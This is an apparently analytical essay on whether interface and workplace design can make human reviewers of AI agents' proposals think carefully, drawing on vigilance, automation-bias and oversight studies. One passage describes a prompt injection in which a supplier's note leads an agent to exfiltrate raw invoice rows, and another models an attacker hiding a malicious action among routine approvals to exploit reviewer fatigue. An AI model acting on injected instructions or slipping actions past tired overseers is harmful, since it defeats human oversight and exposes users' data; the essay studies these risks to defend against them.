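# Can system design guarantee careful human judgement in human-in-the-loop decisions?

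## What a human reviewer is asked to do, and why attention fails

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine proposes a decision and a human reviewer must approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. Insurers, hospitals, banks and armies run such systems, and lawmakers have come to rely on the human review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard for high-risk systems, and that overseers are expected to guard against relying on those systems too much. A law can require a person to be present, but people disagree about whether system design can also make that person think, or can only make thoughtless approval visible, make it traceable and attach consequences to it.

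### One insurance claim, from proposal to payment

Suppose a householder claims £4,000 after a pipe floods the kitchen, and the insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a large language model inside software that repeatedly plans, acts with the available tools and observes the outcome. This software, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and can hold an action at an approval checkpoint until a person releases it.

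Here the agent processes the claim form, the policy and the plumber's report. It matches the words "corroded joint" to a clause that limits cover for slow leaks, and it proposes to pay £1,150. But according to the second page of the plumber's report, the joint gave way overnight, which entitles the householder to the full £4,000. The harness pauses and shows a claims handler a short summary, the proposed sum, two buttons and a link to the documents. The handler clicks "approve", and the payment and a letter go out. The step takes perhaps twenty seconds.

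An insurer might put a handler at that checkpoint for any of three reasons. The obvious one is to catch errors. The second is legitimacy, because people may accept a disappointing decision from a person who had the power to decide otherwise but resent the same decision from a program. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The third is to have someone who must explain the decision afterwards. That duty is answerability, and it becomes accountability when consequences may follow.

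A review can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. The handler's click gave the insurer a name to record against the decision, and would have done so whether or not the handler opened the plumber's report, but it caught no errors. It is arguable whether the click made the decision legitimate, though a householder who learnt about the twenty seconds would probably say it didn't.

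Review is careful when the reviewer examines the relevant evidence and would have decided differently if it had pointed the other way. Approval without careful review is rubber-stamping. Both definitions deliberately leave out the outcome, because it is an unreliable sign of care. If the agent is right about 99 claims in 100, a handler who approves everything unread is also right about 99 in 100, while a careful handler can approve a wrong payment because the plumber lied. A single approval of a correct proposal doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful, because it doesn't show what they would have done with different evidence.

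### What a guarantee could mean

When somebody says that a system "guarantees" careful human judgement, the word can carry at least three meanings.

1. **Certainty in every case.** Each time, without exception, the reviewer thinks carefully. A single lapse refutes the claim.

2. **A bounded error rate over many cases.** For example, reviewers stop at least 99% of wrong proposals. This can be true even though a particular reviewer was half asleep on a particular afternoon. It also takes a lot of evidence to establish. If reviewers face 300 wrong proposals and stop every one, the insurer can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%. Where one proposal in a thousand is wrong, ordinary work would need some 300,000 cases to supply those 300 errors, which is one reason for planting seeded errors, known mistakes mixed in with real cases.

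3. **A procedure that somebody followed.** The handler opened the report, kept it open for two minutes and typed a reason. Software can enforce all of that almost perfectly, because these are events on a computer. The thinking is not. Bainbridge mentions the old practice of making control-room operators keep a log so that they would attend to their instruments, and remarks that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

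People can easily achieve the third and believe they have achieved the first. The serious argument is mostly about the second, which requires a way to measure reviewers.

### Ability and willingness

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong proposals they stop, and their false rejection rate is the share of correct proposals they stop. Either rate is of little use without the other, since a handler who rejects every claim has a catch rate of 100%. *Beyond detection rate* makes the same complaint about much research on attention, because a detection rate alone hides the observer's leaning towards one answer.

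Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s and 1960s, separates the two ingredients. Imagine that every proposal leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Correct proposals produce a bell curve of impressions, wrong ones produce a second bell curve further up the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever falls above some threshold, the criterion. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, measures the ability to tell good from bad:

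d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who rejects at random, stopping 5% of wrong proposals and 5% of correct ones, has a d′ of zero. The position of the criterion is separate from d′ and reflects how willing the reviewer is to reject.

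Three invented reviewers show why the separation is worth the trouble.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| B | 42% | 1% | 2.1 |
| C | 42% | 10% | 1.1 |

B reads claims exactly as well as A but catches about half as many errors, because B rejects a claim only when nearly sure it is wrong. C is worse at reading claims. A manager who counts caught errors cannot tell B from C, although B may need only permission to hold up payments, while C needs better evidence, more time or training.

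Reviewers also have a reason to drift from A towards B. If 100 of 10,000 claims are wrong, A stops 80 of them along with 990 correct claims, so more than nine in ten of A's rejections are needless. B stops 42 wrong claims and 99 correct ones. If a supervisor complains about each needless delay, B receives a tenth as many complaints as A.

The formula gives no value for d′ when a handler never rejects anything, which is where one would most like to use it. Both rates are then zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. For a handler who rejects very rarely, d′ is unreliable because it rests on a few events.

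### Watching for something that seldom happens

The study of failing attention began with research on radar operators. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why airborne operators were missing German submarines. The men were trained and had every reason to try, yet *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the performance of tank crews, notes that they missed more signals the longer they watched.

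Mackworth's laboratory version, published in 1948, was a clock without numbers. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white surface one step per second and skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes. Participants had to report the skips. Some watched for an hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Later researchers named this fall the vigilance decrement.

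The break restored performance completely. A telephone message one hour in, urging participants to try harder, also improved performance sharply. Mackworth told another group to expect more signals after an hour, when a simulated aircraft would enter a danger zone, but this had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the telephone message's effect to the interruption and holds that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If so, a banner that reads "please check carefully" is unlikely to help.

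Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities for much more than half an hour is beyond human capacity. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that the decline for stationary signals was small, about a tenth, and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals to eye fatigue. He also criticised experimenters for giving their subjects hardly any practice, and called the decline "more presumed than established". That phrase is too harsh, since many experimenters have reproduced the decline, but the loss he found for stationary signals is well short of a collapse in attention.

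Researchers have not settled what exactly declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers become more reluctant to report a signal, a shift of criterion. In the same year J. Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). Jerison and Pickett offered a simpler possibility, that people stop looking. A spell of not looking lowers both correct detections and false alarms, and as *The vigilance decrement* explains, the resulting figures are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes. The difference matters in practice because a clearer explanation on the screen might help a reviewer who is looking but hesitating, but it will not help one who has stopped looking.

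### When errors are rare

A claim stays on the handler's screen until the handler acts, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments vanish. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, since a mammogram stays available until it is read. But the targets are rare in both vigilance experiments and mammography. Among women who attend breast screening in North America, three or four in a thousand have cancer.

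In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial version of airport baggage screening and varied how often a bag contained a target. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites later work that shows the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers, so training does not prevent it.

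This means that improving an agent can make its reviewer worse at spotting the errors that remain. Suppose, as a rough analogy, that reviewers miss wrong insurance proposals at the same rates as screeners miss targets in luggage. If the agent errs in 10% of claims and the reviewer misses 16% of those errors, 1.6 wrong payments get through per hundred claims. If the agent improves until it errs in only 1% of claims, the reviewer misses 30% of the errors, and 0.3 wrong payments get through per hundred. The system is safer, but the reviewer now removes 0.7 errors per hundred claims instead of 8.4, for the same wages.

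The effect is also particularly stubborn, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists what Wolfe's group tried in seven experiments, including pairing up searchers, forcing people to answer more slowly, and mixing in more common targets. Only bursts of trials with many targets, with feedback on each answer, raised the detection of rare targets. The bursts also raised false alarms, which suggests that they worked at least partly by making people more willing to say "yes". Since forcing people to slow down did not improve detection, disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds may not help reviewers catch rare errors.

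*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that people may miss rare things in plain view partly because they fall into the motor habit of pressing "absent". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation in its title. The researchers had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often their minds wandered. On this account, much of the problem with rare errors is the familiar vigilance problem, in which the searcher's mind has left the task.

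### Following the machine

A human-in-the-loop reviewer usually sees a suggested answer, unlike Mackworth's and Wolfe's participants. This introduces automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the machine did not flag.

The founding experiment, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared performance in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended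 actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (about 65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one student followed none.

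The students' own estimates of the aid's accuracy do not fit the explanation that they had too much faith in it. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they followed it anyway. Telling reviewers that the system makes mistakes is the easiest remedy, but the students in this experiment had already been told.

Across all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the research as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. That seems fair for the events on which the aid failed, but removing the aid would have produced more errors overall. The students were earning course credit, and a tracking task demanded most of their attention, so a professional with one claim to consider might do better.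 However, the students had contrary evidence that was infallible, simple and already on the screen, and few claims handlers have that.

A handler who pays £1,150 because the agent proposed it makes an error of commission, and one who lets a fraudulent claim through because the agent raised no warning makes an error of omission. Skitka's report distinguishes two possible explanations for errors of commission. People may never look at the contrary evidence, or they may look at it and then discount it. Putting the plumber's second page on the main screen would help a handler who would otherwise not look at it, but perhaps not at all one who would read it and discount it.

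### The skill that supervision needs

Bainbridge argued that automation also erodes a reviewer's ability to do the job, even if they pay attention. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly stepping in when something has gone wrong. This is harder than routine work, yet manual skill deteriorates without use, people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it, and the relevant kind of knowledge grows only through practice with feedback. The operator is therefore least prepared for the hardest cases. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators who relied on their old skills, and that later generations would not have those skills.

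Much of this applies to the insurance office. A handler who spent fifteen years settling water-damage claims knows that "corroded joint" is not enough to tell whether a leak was slow, but a successor who has only ever clicked "approve" may not know this.

She also argues that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concluded that when the computer weighs too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, the monitor has "an impossible task" and can judge only whether the result seems broadly acceptable. She cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance, because they still made the decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. Proper checking can cost the insurer as much as doing the work by hand, which is the cost it bought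 the agent to save.

*Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with scattered studies of process operators, but it doesn't measure how much skill a supervisor loses or how fast. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people are losing skills to AI in the same way. They cite studies that report weaker critical thinking and fading skills among heavy AI users, along with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. In other research they cite, experienced programmers trust an agent to do what its stated plan says, and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. Experts rely on the agent most when they are slightly outside their own field, for instance when using a new programming language. Beginners may never acquire the skill.

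Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and some of this evidence is only indirectly related to the claim it supports. Lower brain connectivity during essay writing does not show that the writer would catch fewer errors in someone else's essay. A more direct test would compare the same reviewers' d′ on cases they judge unaided, before and after a year of working with an AI system. Bainbridge's reasoning makes the direction of the effect plausible, but these studies leave its size very uncertain.

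Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case about approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests for approval accumulate, because it is visible in daily use. A coding agent repeatedly asks for permission, and after granting it enough times, the programmer stops reading the requests. Anthropic has studied this habit among users of its own coding agent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals can feed back into training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so if they count approvals as a sign of good work, each careless approval becomes a small piece of evidence that the agent was right. The next version of the agent may then repeat the error, with a less practised person there to stop it.

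## The view that careful judgement can be designed for

The lapses that Mackworth and Wolfe measured varied with working conditions. Mackworth's watchers recovered after a break, and Wolfe's volunteers missed fewer targets when targets were common. Neither improvement required more conscientious people. Those who believe that design can produce careful judgement build on these results. They argue that if similar people are careful in one setting and careless in another, then the setting, which somebody chose, explains much of the carelessness.

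At the pace of the handler who clicked "approve" after twenty seconds, a person would get through 1,260 claims in a seven-hour day. A handler who spends five minutes on each claim has time to read the plumber's report but gets through 84. If the manager sets a target of 400 a day, each claim gets 63 seconds, and the manager has in effect decided that nobody will read the second page. A handler who reads it anyway will miss the target and will usually find that the agent was right.

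*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) makes this argument about government offices. Spatola writes that where time is short and managers reward output, relying on the machine becomes "socially and cognitively rational". He also reports from his own research that people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance later made them worse at spotting even obvious errors. He wants public bodies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and whether the task leaves them time to look. His article gives no figures, so the evidence has to come from experiments that change the conditions and count the errors.

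### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what those conditions would have to supply. Under its definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means they can change what happens. Epistemic access means they know enough about the situation to see a risk and what would avert it. Self-control means they can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing job can prevent. Having fitting intentions means they want to do the job properly.

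Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is a problem for an insurer that mainly wants to record someone as responsible for the decision. If the handler had no time to learn what the plumber wrote, then on this account the handler was neither an effective reviewer nor fully responsible for the wrong payment.

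Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of it a given job needs. They list sixteen factors that help or hinder it, of which five concern the technical design, six the person and five the surroundings. An employer or developer can influence most of them, including some of the personal ones, since training, exhaustion and motivation depend heavily on how the employer organises the work. Conscientiousness, however, is a character trait that the employer can only recruit for. The list supports the view that conditions matter, but it rests largely on reasoning from other research and does not show how much each factor contributes.

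It is easy to give someone authority that exists only on paper. Sterz and colleagues use the term pseudo-option for a choice that makes no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The handler's power to reject is a pseudo-option if a supervisor reverses every rejection. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the outcome than those who had one, and also felt that they knew less. People may see little point in studying a decision they can't change. However, these findings are about how participants felt, and don't show how many errors either group would have caught.

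Mitchell and colleagues' list of remedies builds on the four conditions. They want employers to choose reviewers who know the work, remove targets that reward volume, and keep the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval. A handler who gets a bonus for closed claims doesn't meet the last requirement. Rejecting a proposal also shouldn't be more trouble than approving it. Sterz and colleagues point out that if only rejections require a written report, a reviewer may approve a proposal to avoid writing one.

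Good intentions are the hardest of the four to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of work, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or bad intentions from reviewing badly. It argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed.

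### Making people think before they approve

The most direct remedies are forcing steps, which require the reviewer to think before approving. Mitchell and colleagues' inventory includes several, each meant to work differently.

Recording one's own view first prevents anchoring on the machine's figure. The handler reads the documents and enters a sum before the software shows the agent's £1,150. Someone who has already seen the machine's figure tends to notice the evidence that fits it, whereas a handler who has already entered £4,000 has to explain the difference. The entry also provides a record for later checks.

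Delaying the machine's answer is a gentler version of the same idea. The reviewer looks at the case while waiting and may form a guess. Disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds is different, because the answer is already on the screen and the reviewer can just wait. Another variant shows the machine's answer only when the reviewer asks for it.

A written question, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", comes closest to meeting the definition of careful review. A handler who can answer "a report that the joint failed overnight" knows what to look for in the plumber's report. But a handler can also type a stock answer like "new evidence" four hundred times a day without thinking about the case. Neither trial of forcing steps described below tested such a question.

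In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the other three. They analysed the answers of 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three questions out of four. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing another.

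In one design, participants worked without the AI. In others, they saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, and one version added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The remaining designs had a forcing step. Depending on the design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited thirty seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. Each person worked through two of the designs, with twelve scored questions in each.

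| Share of correct answers | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Ingredient and substitute, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Ingredient and substitute, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, forcing steps cut the share of people who followed its advice from 64% to 48%. This improvement came from changing only the screen. But people with no AI still did much better on these questions, so the forcing steps undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice. The three steps did not differ measurably from one another.

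Across all the questions, forcing steps made no measurable difference, so any benefit when the AI was wrong was probably offset by worse choices when it was right. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people with an immediate explanation picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for people with a forcing step. These are rough estimates and the gap may be due to chance, but we would expect such a gap if forcing steps also make people more willing to reject good advice.

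Needless disagreement with correct suggestions would matter a great deal where errors are rare. In the experiment a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the gain from catching more errors and the loss from needless disagreement roughly cancelled out. If only one in a hundred were wrong, the same rates would yield about one extra correct answer and about 25 extra mistakes over 500 cases. An insurer should know about this trade-off, though it might still accept it if a wrong payment does far more harm than a needless delay.

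Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing steps helped some people more than others. They split participants at the midpoint of a scale called need for cognition, which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the higher-scoring half's accuracy on the full task of ingredient and substitute from 2% to 11%. The lower-scoring half's accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers concluded that forcing steps mainly help people who already like to think. That conclusion seems too strong to me, because the two halves improved by similar amounts on the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

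Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects consumers to abandon systems that demand mental effort, but thinks professionals in medicine or law may tolerate more of it. A claims handler can't abandon the insurer's software, but one who resents having to fill in "your own estimate" can soon learn to type any plausible number.

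### When doctors formed a view first

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tried the first of these remedies in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, aided by a visual display of each sound. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own classification first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer.

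The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it fail in stages. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the display and the sound also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Forming a view before seeing the verdict brought no overall benefit. In the last block, participants who did this scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Every AI suggestion in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these scores are also the share of AI errors that participants caught. With 24 people in each group, the trial is better evidence that forming a view first didn't help than that it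 does harm.

The result is uncomfortable because the participants' initial verdicts on the hearts did not get measurably worse during the study, yet they gave up correct answers when the machine disagreed. The forcing step produced an independent judgement, which is all it can do, but it did not make participants keep that judgement once they saw the AI's. Their confidence in their own first verdicts also fell, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, compared with 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes.

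Deferring to the system was reasonable, given what the researchers had told the doctors. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100 and believes that the system is right in 96. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 22 cases, and the system will be right in about 19 of those. A doctor who believes the advertised figure should therefore usually side with the system. But the figure was no longer true, and a bare verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" did little to help the doctors discover this.

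Recording one's own view may therefore help most when the reviewer can settle the disagreement by checking the evidence. The handler who wrote £4,000 and then sees £1,150 can open the plumber's report. Participants in the meal experiment could look at the plate again. The doctors could replay the recording, but an uncertain sound may be just as uncertain the second time. This could explain why the two trials had different results, although they also differed in their tasks, their participants and how the AI failed.

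Schlicker and colleagues mention another possible benefit, which their trial did not measure. Requiring doctors to reach their own diagnosis takes longer, but it keeps them practising, so it might slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge even if it catches no extra errors today.

### What to show the reviewer

Checking a machine's explanation also takes effort, so explanations are not an easy way to settle disagreements. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. They cite research in which explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. Spatola, drawing on an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, writes that explanations help when following them is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the result.

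The two studies in de Jong and colleagues' *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) fit that account. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The researchers gave some participants only part of an explanation, hoping they would work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. Both tasks allow fairly quick checks, since anyone can add up the length of a proposed route. The handler cannot check an explanation that "the policy limits cover for slow leaks" in this way unless it comes with the page where the plumber describes the leak.

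*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of presenting that kind of evidence. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

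Eighty unpaid volunteers, twenty for each of four interfaces, each judged twelve requests, half of them harmful. The plainest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of events. The fourth, which the researchers call a ledger, linked these same facts and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. For example, it stated that the file came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the user's instructions.

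| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.4 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.6 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.8 |

The last column gives d′ calculated from the pooled approval rates, so its values are approximate. They suggest that people with more evidence became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more likely to refuse. This is the most encouraging result for the design view, because greater suspicion alone would not have changed d′.

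Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the ledger was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each interface. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and their reviewers did not experience the tedium of a job in which harmful requests are rare.

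A ledger also gives the reviewer something new to trust. Software has to trace where each file came from, and when it misses a link, the statement above the buttons will be wrong or incomplete. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and could not decide about six. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could cause automation bias, and propose a study that deliberately gives reviewers bad summaries. Earlier work they cite found that an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

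The invoice example also supports grouping related actions, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, so that an agent finishes a coherent piece of work and presents all the changes together. Otherwise the claims agent might ask the handler to classify the leak as slow, then to apply the limit, then to pay £1,150, and each request would look reasonable given the one before. When the requests are presented together, the handler can see that the whole reduction depends on the words "corroded joint". The handler also makes one decision instead of three, although a large enough batch will again tempt them to skim.

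### Rationing the reviewer's attention

Better evidence takes longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with the log or the ledger spent at least twice as long on a decision as people with the short description, and reported a much heavier workload. If an employer adds evidence without reducing the caseload, the handler may ignore the extra evidence.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this problem for coding agents. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. Each request uses up some of that person's attention. If ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the number that the reviewer can handle while fresh, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

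r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C set at 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 actions that he had labelled himself, most of them dangerous or at least in need of approval. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. Asking for fewer approvals made the simulated system safer because the reviewer had attention left for the dangerous ones.

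An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attacker had a 40% chance of success with only 50 routine actions as cover. Against one that sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had used about 100 routine actions.

No people took part in any of this. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from that assumption. His simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers, and never recovers from fatigue, even after a break. The model shows that more requests for approval can make a system less safe, but an insurer can't use it to work out whether its handlers tire after 25 claims or 250.

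Sending fewer cases to the reviewer has a second advantage that the model leaves out. A good filter makes errors more common among the remaining cases, and reviewers miss a smaller share of errors when they are more common. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and that handlers miss errors at the rates at which Wolfe's volunteers missed targets. A handler who reviews every claim misses 30. If a filter instead passes on 1,000 claims, including 90 of the wrong ones, about one claim in eleven is wrong, and the handler misses about 16% of those, or 14. With the 10 that the filter missed, the insurer makes 24 wrong payments. If the filter finds only 70 of the wrong claims, the total rises to about 41, which is worse than reviewing everything.

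The time saved may matter more. Clicking through 10,000 claims at twenty seconds each takes 56 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, but only 83 if a filter selected 1,000 of them, so a good filter can give reviewers time to read the selected claims properly.

Breaks and rotation protect reviewers' remaining attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long or risky tasks among several people, and rotation between work with and without the AI. Working without the AI also gives reviewers practice at the underlying job. Mackworth's experiment is good evidence that rest restores people who watch for rare signals, but it doesn't show how often someone who reads insurance claims needs a break. A break also won't help much if the claims handler returns to a longer queue and the same daily target.

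### A better average

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine these measures because they believe no single one is enough. They proposed the measures but did not test the combination, and the effects may not add up. A handler with a small caseload and the plumber's report on the main screen might gain little from a forcing step, while one with 400 claims a day might treat every forcing step as another box to fill.

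The experiments support the claim that conditions change how many errors people catch. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with the ledger stopped 91 of 120 harmful requests, compared with 54 for those with a short description. An insurer that achieved a similar improvement would send out far fewer wrong payments, which is reason enough to redesign the screen. But those reviewers still approved 29 harmful requests, even though they had good evidence and a short session in which half the requests were harmful. Their catch rate of 76% is well short of a guarantee of 99%. Even 99% would describe the claims as a whole, so the householder with the flooded kitchen would be more likely to get a careful review but could not be sure of one.

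## The view that design can expose careless review but not prevent it

People who hold this view think no interface can catch every harmful request, because software would have to detect careful thought before it could require it. They want designers to build systems that keep evidence of how each reviewer reached each decision, so that somebody can find careless reviews and act on them. People who believe in design would instead look for an even better interface to catch the harmful requests that people approved even with Hossain and colleagues' ledger.

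### What software can enforce

The argument runs in four steps.

1. Software can enforce only what it can observe. It can hold back a payment until the reviewer meets some condition, but it must be able to check the condition.
2. It can observe clicks, waiting time, opened documents and typed text. It cannot observe deliberation.
3. A reviewer can supply each of these without deliberating.
4. So whatever conditions the designer sets, a reviewer can meet them without thinking about the case. No design guarantees careful thought in a single case.

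The first step of the argument is only about enforcement. It is consistent with an employer making careful reading more likely without observing it, for example by cutting the daily target from 400 claims to 84.

The third step is the easiest to doubt because, although anyone can click and wait, some text is hard to produce without looking at the evidence. The insurer's software might ask the handler when the joint gave way, which appears only on the second page of the plumber's report. But the software can mark the answer only if it already has the right one, and then the AI agent could have used that fact before it proposed £1,150. If the software doesn't have the answer, it must accept anything plausible. The handler might also get the answer from a chatbot. Even a handler who finds "overnight" on the page may copy it into the box without considering what it means for the clause on slow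 leaks.

Careful review is also hard to verify because, by definition, it depends on what the reviewer would have done with different evidence. Even a perfect recording of the handler's eye movements and brain activity would not show what they would have decided if the report had been different. Seeded errors come closer to showing this because they test how the handler responds to contrary evidence, but only on other claims.

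### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists call this situation hidden action, or moral hazard: an employer pays for effort but cannot see it. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, analysed what kind of contract the employer should then offer. In his model, an employee's satisfaction is

U(w) − V(a)

where U(w) is the value the employee puts on pay w, and V(a) is the burden of effort a, which grows with effort. The employer sees the result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Holmström notes that the problem can be avoided if the employee doesn't mind risk. Such an employee could bear the gain or loss from every decision and would then have reason to take the right amount of care. No claims handler could afford to make good every wrong payment, so this solution is not open to the insurer.

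Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring the employee also brings no gain when no uncertainty remains afterwards about how the employee's action led to the result. Claims review is far from this case, because approvals made without reading the claim usually turn out right too. Outside these special cases, Harris and Raviv found potential gains from monitoring.

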